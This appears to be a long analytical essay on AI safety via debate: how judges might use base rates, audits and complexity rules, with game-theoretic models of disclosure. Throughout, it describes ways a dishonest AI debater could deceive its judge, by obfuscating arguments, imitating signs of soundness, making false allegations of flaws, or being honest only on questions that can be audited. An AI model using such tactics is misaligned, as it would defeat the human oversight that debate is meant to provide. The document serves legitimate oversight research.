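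A judge does not need a base rate for the reasoning in a machine-checked proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In a comment under *P v NP Papers Galore*, an author claimed to have a machine-checked proof that P and NP are different. A reader opened the file and found a theorem with the right name whose entire content was the word "True". The author replied that the complete version was stored elsewhere.

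Many AI-written proofs still come without such a check. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at the time. Liu reports that within days three had been withdrawn over a sign error and 14 revised. That is 2.4% of the total, but people could not have read 722 research papers in a few days, so this figure is weak evidence of how many are wrong.

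Liu reports that an error filter developed by Nie and colleagues, a project Liu works on, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. A judge who rejected every conclusion that came with a flawed argument would have been wrong about all eleven. However, the preprints are a selected group, written by one of the strongest systems available, and would be a poor guide to what a dishonest debater writes.

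Announcements are a bad source for a base rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody knows how many problems the systems attempted. To count failures as well, they gave five AI models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with up to $300 to spend on each, and accepted only Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. But this is a success rate per problem, and a judge needs the share of offered arguments that are correct. A system that submits a proof only when its confidence is high can solve very few problems and still be right nearly every time it submits one. The third batch of First Proof, from October 2026, can give negative scores for wrong proofs, as Jiang and colleagues note, which favors systems that submit fewer doubtful proofs. Submitting fewer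 of them would raise the share of a system's proofs that are correct even if it became no better at mathematics.

### When rejecting unread claims works

Experts can dismiss claimed solutions to P versus NP fairly safely because many past claims have been settled, certain signs tend to accompany errors, authors do not adapt to the screening, and a mistaken rejection can be reversed. A debate judge would need all four conditions and would have trouble meeting each of them.

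Fortnow's record is useful because the papers in it attack the same problem in familiar ways and experts worked out what was wrong with them. The curl team had hundreds of reports about one program and could usually determine within hours whether a report was valid. A comparable record for a debate judge would consist of arguments on similar questions, by debaters of similar ability, that someone had checked independently of the debate. It would also have to be recent. Someone who relied on the Erdős results from January would have assumed a 6.5% success rate for AI-written proofs, but by June the better systems were solving around half of a set of hard research problems.

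Signs of error are useful only if they appear more often in wrong arguments than in right ones. In amateur mathematics, poor typesetting and ignorance of earlier work accompany mistakes because all three come from not knowing the field. When one model writes both sides of a debate, both arguments come from the same training and have the same fluent style, so such signs lose their value. The curl team's signs of AI authorship lost their value in the same way once careful and careless reporters were using the same tools.

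Amateurs have been slow to adapt. The papers that reached Fortnow in 2025 still contained elementary mistakes that experts had explained in public long before. People with money at stake adapt faster. Brockmeier writes that when Stenberg added a question to curl's submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, it worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. A debater in training is under much stronger pressure to adapt, and may learn to imitate whatever signs of quality the judge rewards.

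A mistaken rejection in mathematics usually delays a theorem's acceptance and deprives its author of credit, but the theorem isn't lost. Heegner's and Royen's proofs stayed in print, where Stark, Latała and Matlak could find them. The curl team went further in July 2026 and refused all vulnerability reports for a month because they were exhausted. Stenberg describes this as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The pause was tolerable partly because reporters could submit the same findings in August. If a debate verdict serves as a training reward, a mistaken rejection has already changed the debaters by the time anyone notices it. The designer could keep the transcripts, correct the verdicts and retrain from an earlier version of the model, but this would fix only the mistakes in debates that someone had gone back to check.

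## Estimating a rate for questions without precedent

When no cases of the same kind have been settled, a judge has to borrow a base rate from questions that resemble the new one in some respect. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. Most questions resemble many others in different respects, so they fit many reference classes, and the base rates of those classes can differ widely. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

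In the earlier example of a new valve for a chemical plant, the defender offers a 400-step calculation to argue that the valve will hold under pressure, and the opponent has not found an error. Suppose that 70% of long engineering calculations by AI debaters have been sound, but only 20% of arguments for the safety of designs with no operating history have been. The valve argument belongs to both classes, neither class contains the other, and nobody has records on long calculations about untried designs. If sound arguments survive attack 95% of the time and flawed ones 90% of the time, the opponent's failure to find an error barely changes either figure. The judge would be 71% confident in the argument using the record of calculations, but 21% confident using the record of untried designs. A judge who accepts arguments that are probably sound, and otherwise rules for the opponent, would therefore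 call the valve safe or unsafe depending on which record they used.

Each debater will cite the reference class that helps their side, and both will quote accurate figures. The usual advice to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help here, because the narrower class (long calculations about untried designs) contains no past cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions has some version of this problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The valve argument then has no single probability of being sound, only one probability given that it is a long calculation and another given that it concerns an untried design. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but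 Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to decide which number to use.

More data would help if it came from cases that belong to both classes. Suppose experts check 20 long calculations about untried designs. About 14 should be sound if the 70% rate holds, and about four if the 20% rate holds. Almost any result would be strong evidence against at least one of the two rates. The problem is therefore less serious for a judge who will rule on thousands of similar debates than for one who will rule once, as long as somebody can check those 20 calculations.

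### Why a debater has no useful track record

When a question has no precedent, people often rely on the source's track record instead. A client who can't follow an engineer's calculations can ask how the engineer's last ten bridges turned out. This doesn't work in self-play, which *AI safety via debate* proposes, because both debaters are copies of one model. If one copy defends a correct answer in every debate and the other defends an incorrect one, exactly half of the model's answers will have been correct, however capable it is. Its track record therefore can't help a judge choose between the two copies.

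Even when a question has no precedent, a judge can use track records for a debater's role, a type of question or a form of argument. If the debaters choose their answers in turn, the first will tend to take the best one, so a judge might learn that first answers are right 95% of the time. If the designer assigns the two answers at random, this falls to 50%. The judge might also find that unrefuted answers are more reliable in mechanics than in relativity, or that arguments from conservation of energy hold up better than arguments that track every force. But every argument has a form and addresses a type of question, so the judge must again choose between overlapping classes.

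The designer has to keep these records, because the debaters can't be relied on to report them. In the interview with Filan, Barnes imagined one debater claiming that energy arguments had worked better on past problems and the other claiming that force arguments had. In principle they could settle this by repeatedly halving the set of training problems, as in the prime-counting game. In practice, a model that has learned to favor a method is unlikely to have retained how that method did on every problem it has seen.

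### Trusting the record too much

Even an accurate record can damage the debate if the judge relies on it. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued along these lines in an online discussion with Christiano and others. He started with the obvious instruction to a judge, to decide for whichever side seems more likely to be right, and applied it to a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers.

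Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. The honest debater should keep halving the list, like the range in the prime-counting game, until the dispute is down to a single pair. By then the judge has seen only two of the numbers and must rely on the debaters' claims about the rest. A judge who distrusts the debaters can't work out the total from this, even if everything the honest debater said was true. Early in training the debaters' statements are unreliable, so this distrust is reasonable, but it gives them little reward for learning to split the sum.

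Suppose the judge trusts whoever answers first, because first answers have nearly always been right. The second debater's objections are then probably false, and the judge has little reason to care whether the first debater can answer them. Even a proven misstatement might not change the verdict, since it might not affect the total. Demski considered adding a rule that whichever debater first says something false loses, and concluded that it would not help. The trusted debater could announce a total and refuse to support it, because any further statement would give the opponent something else to attack. The debaters built up their good record under scrutiny, which ends once the judge trusts the record.

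Demski conceded that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wanted an argument for it. Another suggestion was to hide from the judge which debater answered first. Demski pointed out that the debaters might reveal the order, since an answer can look like one chosen after seeing a better one.

When judges reject long arguments using base rates, those arguments may go unchecked, because an opponent who can win without finding an error has no reason to look for one.

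Christiano replied that the judge's trust should depend on how much of the debate remains. If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of their statements in a debate of N rounds. If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement, and whoever wins there wins the whole debate. A debater who gives supporting claims also beats an opponent who gives none and doesn't challenge those claims.

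This works well for the sum. The judge can check a claim about two numbers directly. A false claim about four numbers must involve a false claim about some pair, so it would lose to a challenge, and the same reasoning extends to eight numbers, sixteen and so on up to 1,024. The judge can accept an unchallenged total without knowing anything about the debaters' past, because the opponent could have won by challenging a false one. The 2019 rules described by Barnes and colleagues applied the same idea to concessions. If the debaters stopped before using all their rounds, the judge was to assume that any objection a debater had conceded would probably have succeeded.

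Christiano granted that the assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, a judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. That is enough in the sum example, because an opponent who can add knows which half is wrong. It isn't enough when the argument is obfuscated, because the opponent would probably challenge a true subclaim and lose. The judge then correctly assumes that the dishonest debater could have defended every statement in a shorter debate, but still reaches the wrong answer.

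Small chances of error also add up over a large argument. If each of 1,024 unchallenged leaves has a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%.

Christiano called it an open research question what a judge can infer when an answer is defensible in a debate of a given length. One approach is to measure how often such answers are correct.

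### Finding out which answers were right

The most direct method is to hold debates on questions that events will settle later, such as whether a component will fail within a year or whether a planned experiment will find an effect. The designer then compares the verdicts with the answers once they are known. Neither the debaters nor the judge can have learned the answers beforehand. The comparison produces a rate for answers rather than for arguments, but a judge who has to name a winner needs the rate for answers.

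But the results arrive late, and a record that lags by two years could miss a swing as large as the one in curl's reports. If the plant never installs the valves the judge rejects, the record will include false acceptances but no false rejections. Some questions never resolve, such as how a system would behave in an emergency that its operators prevent.

Planted questions, such as those in the physics debates, give results immediately because the designer already has the answers. The judge does not have them, and the judge's ignorance must be realistic. In the later experiments, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

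Planting answers, some of them deliberately wrong, is good for measuring how often flawed arguments survive an attack. It can't measure how many arguments are sound in ordinary use, because the designer decides how many of the planted answers are wrong. If the designer makes half of them wrong and opponents miss 90% of the flaws, only the 90% is a finding.

Planted questions are also an unusual selection. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one clearly right answer that the experimenters could understand and the debaters could explain. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly show what happens, but the team couldn't easily find a compelling explanation of why. Other questions turned out to have a reasonable case for a second answer. Leaving such questions out makes sense when testing a debate format, but a rate estimated from the rest will probably be too favorable,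 because it omits cases where experts know the answer but can't give a good argument for it.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe to use inside the company. They suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the same obstacle, since researchers would ideally like to know that judges are improving on questions where nobody can say what improvement would mean.

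Barnes described to Filan a proposal called imitative generalization, which is meant to make it less risky to generalize from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Suppose every husky in a set of labeled photographs is standing in snow. A model trained on them may learn to recognize snow. People who know nothing about breeds can still say that a rule about fur and ears is more plausible than a rule about the background. The proposal is to score each rule on both its plausibility to people and its fit to the photographs. A designer could treat reference classes the same way, and ask engineers whether they would expect a rate measured on textbook mechanics to hold for valves. Barnes said nobody yet had a version of the proposal that seemed likely to work.

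Even when no one knows the answer to a whole question, experts with far more time than the judge can check leaves chosen at random from ordinary debates. Each debate follows only one line of argument, so the auditors also have to make the debaters expand branches that nobody disputed. The audit measures the share of leaves that are false, which can be tiny even when many arguments are unsound. If half of all arguments are sound and the other half are obfuscated, with one false leaf in 1,024, then only one leaf in 2,048 is false overall. An audit of 300 leaves would have an 86% chance of finding no false leaves.

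A leaf audit is therefore a poor guide to arguments that a single error can overturn, but it is a better way to check the judge. If experts decide 300 leaves that the judge has already decided, they learn how often the judge is wrong about small claims.

### What 300 clean audits would show

To measure how often verdicts are wrong, the designer has to audit whole debates. That means picking debates at random, establishing the correct answers by some independent method and comparing them with the verdicts. Suppose 300 audits find no wrong verdict. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The largest error rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is given by

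(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of the verdicts are wrong. When audits find no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of audits. If the audits had found one wrong verdict, the limit would be about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the designer would need about 3,000 audits without an error.

The limit applies only to questions like the ones audited. If just 30 of the 300 debates depended on a long unchecked argument, the limit for such debates is based on 30 clean audits and is 9.5%. Questions that nobody can answer independently, which are the ones debate is meant for, never enter the sample, so the limit doesn't apply to them. A model that could recognize which questions could be audited might also answer only those questions honestly.

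It takes far fewer audits to justify rejecting a kind of argument than to justify trusting it. If five randomly chosen arguments of that kind are all unsound, the same formula shows with 95% confidence that fewer than half of such arguments are sound. If 20 out of 20 are unsound, the limit is 14%. An argument with a false conclusion must contain an error, so the auditor can show that it is unsound without finding the error. A designer who can audit a few dozen debates of the right kind could therefore learn whether base-rate rejection is justified there, long before having enough evidence to trust the arguments that remain.

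All these figures also depend on the debaters being like those tested, but debaters change as they train. Buhl and colleagues plan for this by regularly retraining the agent while it is in use, with every answer subject to debate. The retraining is meant to keep the error rate below a fixed limit. They restrict the plan to settings where serious harm would require many errors. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions, and the run is acceptable only if sabotage would require many more than ten.

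However, the retraining rewards whatever the judge accepts. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to average out over training but worry about systematic ones. If the judge consistently accepts a certain kind of bad argument, further training will not correct this and may encourage it, so the developer needs new audits against independent answers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on safety cases for AI alignment for rarely treating safety as something to manage throughout a system's life, as safety-critical industries do. Buhl and colleagues' plan continues into deployment, but a base rate measured only once, before release, would be open to that criticism. To keep the 1% limit up to date, the designer would need another 300 independently answered questions after every substantial round of training.

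## Allowing for debaters who choose how complex an argument is

Even frequent audits can't keep a base rate accurate if using the rate changes what debaters do. Once verdicts depend on how complex an argument is, debaters in training will learn to use whichever level of complexity wins. Keeping the rule secret would only delay this, because debaters learn from the verdicts.

### How the rate moves when a judge acts on it

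Suppose debaters defend 100 answers, 70 of them correct. Of the correct answers, 50 have a simple argument that the judge can check, and that argument always wins. The other 20 have only complex arguments, which are too long for the judge or the opponent to check. At first, debaters defend 20 of the 30 incorrect answers with simple arguments and 10 with complex ones. The judge wrongly accepts one in ten of the simple arguments for incorrect answers and rejects the rest.

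In an audit of these debates, 20 of the 30 complex arguments (67%) support correct answers. If false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the judge should accept complex arguments when more than 50% of them support correct answers, so it should accept these. But a dishonest debater then wins every time with a complex argument and only one time in ten with a simple one. After enough training, all 30 incorrect answers come with complex arguments, and the share of complex arguments that support correct answers falls to 20 in 50, or 40%. A judge that learns this should reject all complex arguments, which means rejecting 20 of the 70 correct answers, or 29%.

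Complex arguments now never win, so dishonest debaters go back to simple ones, which win a tenth of the time. The share of complex arguments that support correct answers then rises above 50%, so the judge should start accepting them. A judge who keeps updating could repeat this cycle indefinitely, always acting on a rate that was accurate one stage earlier.

There is an equilibrium at which nobody gains by changing. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a complex argument, and let *x* be the number of incorrect answers that come with one. Dishonest debaters will use both forms only if both win equally often, so *a* must be 10%. The judge will accept some complex arguments and reject others only if exactly half of them support correct answers:

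20 / (20 + x) = 1/2, so x = 20

In equilibrium, 20 of the 30 incorrect answers come with complex arguments, and the judge accepts one in ten complex arguments, whoever makes them. The judge therefore rejects 18 of the 70 correct answers, or 26%.

| Stage | Incorrect answers argued in complex form | Share of complex arguments that support correct answers | What the judge does with complex arguments | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
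|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 10 | 67% | Accepts all | 12 |
| Dishonest debaters adapt | 30 | 40% | Accepts all | 30 |
| Judge adapts | 30 | 40% | Rejects all | 20 |
| Dishonest debaters adapt again | 0 | 100% | Rejects all | 23 |
| Equilibrium | 20 | 50% | Accepts 10% | 21 |

The judge gets at least 21 verdicts wrong at any fixed acceptance rate once the debaters have adapted to it. The number was as low as 12 at the first audit only because most dishonest debaters had not yet discovered complex arguments.

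The equilibrium share is 50% because that is the judge's cutoff. With a cutoff *t* above 40%, the same calculation gives x = 20(1 − t)/t. If the judge required 90% confidence, only about two incorrect answers would come with complex arguments. A designer who audited those debates would find that 90% of complex arguments supported correct answers, and might conclude that the judge could safely accept them all. If the judge did so, the other 28 incorrect answers would soon come with complex arguments too. Honest debaters would not benefit from the high share, because the judge would still accept only a tenth of their complex arguments.

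The results improve if opponents can find some of the errors. Suppose they expose half of the incorrect answers that come with complex arguments, and never persuade the judge of an error that isn't there. Even if dishonest debaters use complex arguments for all 30 incorrect answers, only 15 of those answers remain unexposed, alongside 20 correct ones. Each remaining argument then has a 57% chance of supporting a correct answer, so the judge can accept them all, with 15 wrong verdicts. In this example, opponents need to expose just over a third of the incorrect answers for a judge with a 50% cutoff to accept the remaining arguments. An opponent who can find errors in that many obfuscated arguments helps the judge more than a more precise base rate would.

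### Skepticism as a way to get simpler arguments

So far we have assumed that honest debaters argue the same way whatever the judge does. But a judge who distrusts complexity gives them a reason to simplify, and economists have worked out when this kind of pressure succeeds.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may withhold data or report it vaguely but may not say anything false. Suppose the product has a quality score from 1 to 10. A salesman with a 10 will reveal it. Buyers can then infer that a salesman who stays silent has at most a 9, so a salesman with a 9 will reveal that too, and so on down. If buyers assume the worst about anything withheld, sellers therefore disclose everything, which is known as the unraveling result. The other standard source is *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private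 Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981).

In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't overestimate on average, so the buyer's estimate must always equal the one the full data would support.

In a debate, a short argument that the judge can check is like full disclosure, and a complex argument is like a vague report. If every correct answer had a short argument that was easy to produce, honest debaters would produce it, so only incorrect answers would come with complex arguments and the judge could safely reject them. The result assumes that communication takes no effort or money and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The 20 correct answers with only complex arguments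 violate the first condition. Their debaters have nothing simpler to disclose, and the judge can't distinguish them from debaters who are hiding an error.

Barnes and Christiano explain why honest debaters would often be in this position. An expert who reached an answer by a shortcut has to either justify the shortcut to the judge or lay out the whole argument without it, and the result can be much longer than the expert's original reasoning. They think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time using only steps a layperson could verify.

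Partial success also makes things worse for the honest debaters who can't simplify. Suppose pressure from a skeptical judge leads honest debaters to find short arguments for 15 of the 20 correct answers they had defended with complex ones. If dishonest debaters still use complex arguments for all 30 incorrect answers, the share of complex arguments that support correct answers falls from 40% to 5 in 35, or 14%. The judge now has a stronger case for rejecting complex arguments, and doing so would reject only 7% of all correct answers, down from 29%. But the designer may have most wanted a debate for those five answers, since nobody has found a simpler way to establish them.

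Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports as many of the most favorable items as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A judge who has time to check only 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument is in a similar position. If the debater chose the 50 steps, the judge would learn almost nothing from finding them all correct, because a debater with one bad step could leave it out.

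AI debate deals with a debater's control over complexity by letting the opponent choose what to present too. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. One with little or no prior knowledge or sophistication can still manage if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters' interests are directly opposed, so this is encouraging for weak judges. However, the parties in this analysis compete by supplying verifiable information, and an opponent facing an obfuscated argument has none to supply.

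### When honest debaters choose complexity too

A judge who leans toward accepting arguments may get complex ones from honest debaters too. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a sender who wants a receiver to approve a product, such as a company seeking certification. The sender knows whether the product is good or bad and chooses how complex to make the report on it. A good product has a natural level of complexity, and a report that is simpler or more complex than that is harder to write. The receiver sees the report's complexity and decides how much effort to put into understanding it, with complex reports being harder to understand. The receiver then gets an imperfect signal of the product's quality and approves or rejects it.

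Perez-Richet and Prady assume that a sender with a bad product can manage any level of complexity that would be worthwhile for a sender with a good one. Both kinds of sender then choose the same level, because the receiver would identify and reject a sender with a bad product who chose a different one. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore can't use complexity to judge quality. If 70% of products are good, 70% of complex reports describe good products.

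There are many such equilibria, and Perez-Richet and Prady focus on the ones that are best for senders with good products, since senders with bad products have to copy them. The outcome then depends on what the receiver would do without reading the report. As reports get more complex, a receiver who would reject the product becomes less discerning and harder to persuade. Both effects hurt good products, so their senders simplify. A receiver who would approve the product also becomes less discerning, but sets a lower standard. If the standard falls enough, even senders with good products prefer reports that are more complex than they need to be.

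The paper gives a sufficient condition for senders to make reports needlessly complex when the receiver's signals follow a bell curve. If 70% of products are good and wrongly approving a product is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the condition is that the average signals for good and bad products differ by less than 1.3 standard deviations, even when the receiver understands as much as possible. At a difference of 1.3, the receiver would approve about 90% of good products and half of bad ones. More complexity pushes the receiver toward approving everything, which benefits a sender with a good product who would otherwise face a 10% chance of rejection.

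A receiver would reject without reading if the prior is below the cutoff from the earlier discussion of how bad mistakes are. A judge who starts out 70% confident in an answer should therefore expect simpler arguments if the cutoff is 80%, and possibly more complex ones if it is 60%. Malenko (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified version of the model in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2021). In Malenko's version, the seller doesn't know whether the product is good but chooses how often the buyer's signal of its quality will be wrong. If the buyer would accept without any information, the seller makes the signal useless. If the chance of a good product is above 50% but too low for the buyer to accept without information, the seller makes the signal perfectly accurate.

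Both models suggest that judges may get more complex arguments as debaters become more reliable. If training raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 90%, an 80% cutoff that used to encourage simple arguments no longer does. Perez-Richet and Prady similarly expect optimism about the products, or a sender's good reputation, to encourage complexity in certification. They also show that the receiver is always worse off in a more complex equilibrium.

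This is a better argument for a strict cutoff than the base rate of complex arguments, because it doesn't depend on most complex arguments being wrong. But neither model includes an opponent, and training might not lead debaters to the equilibrium that honest ones prefer. Perez-Richet and Prady also give all good products the same natural complexity. In a debate, some correct answers can be argued in two lines, while others need a thousand steps. A cutoff that encourages honest debaters to be brief when they can may leave them no way to win when the correct answer needs a long argument.

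### Receivers who are not skeptical enough

The unraveling result also requires receivers to be suspicious, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2022), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested this in a laboratory. Each sender learned a secret number and had to report it truthfully, but could report it as a string of numbers that added up to it and choose how long the string was. Receivers earned more for guessing accurately, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

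Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and this was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them. Fully skeptical receivers would have assumed that a long string concealed a low number, and senders would then have had no reason to use one. Jin and colleagues suggest that receivers may not have realized why senders were complicating their reports, or may have been overconfident about how well they could work out the answer.

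The experiment supports giving judges an explicit rule about complexity. A judge who relied on impressions of each argument would probably be too trusting, and a model trained to imitate people's verdicts could learn the same mistake. But every sender in the experiment could report the number simply without penalty, so a receiver could assume the worst about a long string without being unfair to senders with high numbers. An honest debater may have no short argument to give, so the same assumption could be unfair in a debate.

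### Imitating the signs of a sound argument

A judge might try to separate sound complex arguments from flawed ones by their other features, as Aaronson does with claimed proofs. Suppose 80% of sound complex arguments have some feature, such as a careful list of assumptions, and only 20% of flawed ones do. If 40% of complex arguments are sound, a complex argument with this feature has a 73% chance of being sound. Once dishonest debaters learn to include the feature in 80% of flawed arguments, the chance falls back to 40%.

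In the model by Perez-Richet and Prady, a sign keeps its value if imitating it takes a dishonest debater more effort than winning is worth, while an honest debater can still manage it. Good style fails this test when both debaters are copies of one model. A complete machine-checked proof of the exact claim passes, because a dishonest debater cannot produce one for a false statement, however hard it tries. But a debater can quite easily produce something that looks like such a proof.

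A case from August 2026 illustrates this, whatever the people involved intended. A company called AIX Global Innovations claimed to have solved all six open Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, by spending about $60,000 on IBM quantum computing time. It then released a package of Lean code for anyone to verify. Ivezic (2026), in *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems*, examined the package and found that it proved none of the claimed results.

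For four of the problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, Lean had checked only that the conclusion follows from certain premises. Those premises contained the hard mathematics, and the company attributed them to a proprietary computation. For the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, the package defined the statement but did not prove it. For the Hodge conjecture, a claim about a broad class of geometric objects, the package verified some arithmetic about two short lists of numbers.

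The company pointed out that Lean's report on the axioms behind these results was clean, but Ivezic explains that the report doesn't list premises that appear in the theorem itself. A theorem of the form "if P is true, then P is true" gets a clean report without showing whether P is true. Reading the six formal statements would have revealed most of the problem, and the package even included an audit script that marked the four results as conditional.

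The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude came about two months later. A judge who looked only for a machine-checked file and a clean axiom report would have treated the two alike. To tell them apart, someone has to confirm that the theorem has no unproved premises and that its definitions mean what they should. The first check is easy, but the second can require an expert. Most debates are about questions that nobody can yet state in Lean. In those debates, a dishonest debater can do the same thing in ordinary language by giving hundreds of careful steps that all depend on one unsupported assumption.

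### Alleging flaws without finding any

The opponent's behavior will change too. If the judge tends to reject complex arguments that an opponent disputes, a dishonest opponent can claim that a sound one must contain an error somewhere. As in the RSA-2048 example from Barnes and Christiano, the judge can't easily tell this claim from an honest objection to an obfuscated argument.

An opponent who gains from this allegation will make it in every debate, as a critic trained to attack everything would. The judge then learns nothing from it, because opponents make it equally often against sound and flawed arguments. The judge could ignore any allegation that doesn't identify a flawed step, but an honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument can't identify one, so the judge would be ignoring true allegations along with false ones.

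Debate rules can discourage false allegations by making opponents lose points for them. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which subclaim the debate turns to next. Debaters can also state probabilities, and a scoring rule rewards them for accuracy. Awarding the win to whoever's probability was closer to the outcome would encourage exaggeration. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% would beat one who says 98% in 98% of debates. Under the scoring rule, the exaggerator loses so many points in the other 2% that the honest debater scores higher on average.

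Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, and the argument's defender says 99.9999%. The judge checks one step at random, and each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the result. The opponent's average advantage is

0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.999999) + 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000001) ≈ 0.006

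If the argument is sound, an opponent who makes the same allegation loses about 0.001 points every time. The scoring favors the right debater in both cases, but this takes many debates to show. When the argument is flawed, the opponent's entire advantage comes from a 6.9-point win that happens once in a thousand debates. In the other 999, the opponent loses 0.001 points, just as it would if the argument were sound.

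The scheme also requires an extremely accurate judge. If the judge wrongly faults 1% of true steps, an opponent who alleges a hidden flaw in a sound argument gains 0.07 points on average. That is more than ten times the reward for a true allegation when the judge is accurate. Training would then encourage false allegations.

Opponents can also make an argument more complex than its author intended. If the judge counts steps, an opponent can dispute one true subclaim after another until the honest debater has to expand a short argument into a long one, and then point to its length. If the judge counts only the steps in the original argument, a dishonest debater can pack a thousand steps into twenty broad subclaims and call the argument simple. A better measure would be the work needed to check the whole argument, including the steps behind each subclaim. But to estimate that, the judge would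 have to know how much support each subclaim needs, which the debaters are likely to dispute.

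## Measuring what the rule costs honest debaters

However a judge measures complexity, a rule against complex arguments will make some honest debaters lose. In the example of 100 answers, a judge who turned down every complex argument rejected 29% of the correct answers, but those numbers were invented. The physics debates give a better idea of what an honest argument looks like when a debater has to defend every step.

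### The size of an honest argument

Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments as trees, in which each subclaim rests on the subclaims below it. The tree for one question already had about 30 nodes when they had expanded less than half of it. The tree for another question, "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf.

The two sides disagreed very little about the leaves. In the largest disagreement, the honest answer gave a statement a probability of about 100% and the dishonest answer gave it 96%. A judge has to be very sure of a statement to prefer the first figure. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the debate uses the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier. If the judge thinks the statement has probability p, the honest debater comes out ahead only when

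p × ln(0.999 / 0.96) + (1 − p) × ln(0.001 / 0.04) > 0

This requires p to be above about 98.9%, which fits the finding that judges often needed 99% confidence. A judge who is 98% sure of a true statement would favor the dishonest debater.

Small doubts also add up over the whole argument. The table shows how confident a judge can be that every node is right if the doubts about different nodes are independent. The last column is there because a tree that has 30 nodes when it is less than half expanded will probably have more than 60 when fully expanded.

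| Confidence in each node | All of 30 nodes | All of 60 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 29% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

Every node could be true in all of these cases. A judge who needs 90% confidence, as in the valve example, would still reject a correct 30-node argument after becoming 99% sure of each node. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by claiming that each node is 96% likely to be true, which sounds like a modest doubt but implies a 71% chance that the argument is wrong somewhere.

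Independence is a strong assumption, but it matters less in the 99% row than in the 96% row. In the 99% row, if a single worry lies behind all the judge's doubts, such as whether the judge has understood what pressure is, confidence in the whole argument could be as high as 99%. It can't be below 70%, because thirty doubts of 1% add up to at most 30%. In the 96% row, confidence could be anywhere from zero to 96%.

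More reliable judgments about leaves would help honest debaters a lot. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three judges are each right about a leaf 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.5% of the time. The chance of getting all 30 leaves right then rises from 29% to 87%. Using three judges takes three times as much human work, and it helps little if they share a misconception about physics.

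An honest debater can also lose by presenting a good case badly. In "Three bergs", the honest debater's answer was correct, but Barnes and Christiano expected that side to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, because the debater hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it. The debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

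### Why the checkable version is so long

Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning patterns from data. Debate is designed to verify the first. Suppose an engineer has inspected hundreds of valves and recognizes a vibration that usually comes before a crack. The engineer's reasoning takes one step, but to check the conclusion, a judge who has never seen a valve would need either the evidence from all those past cases or a calculation of the stresses from basic physics. The engineer may never have done that calculation and could easily make a mistake in it.

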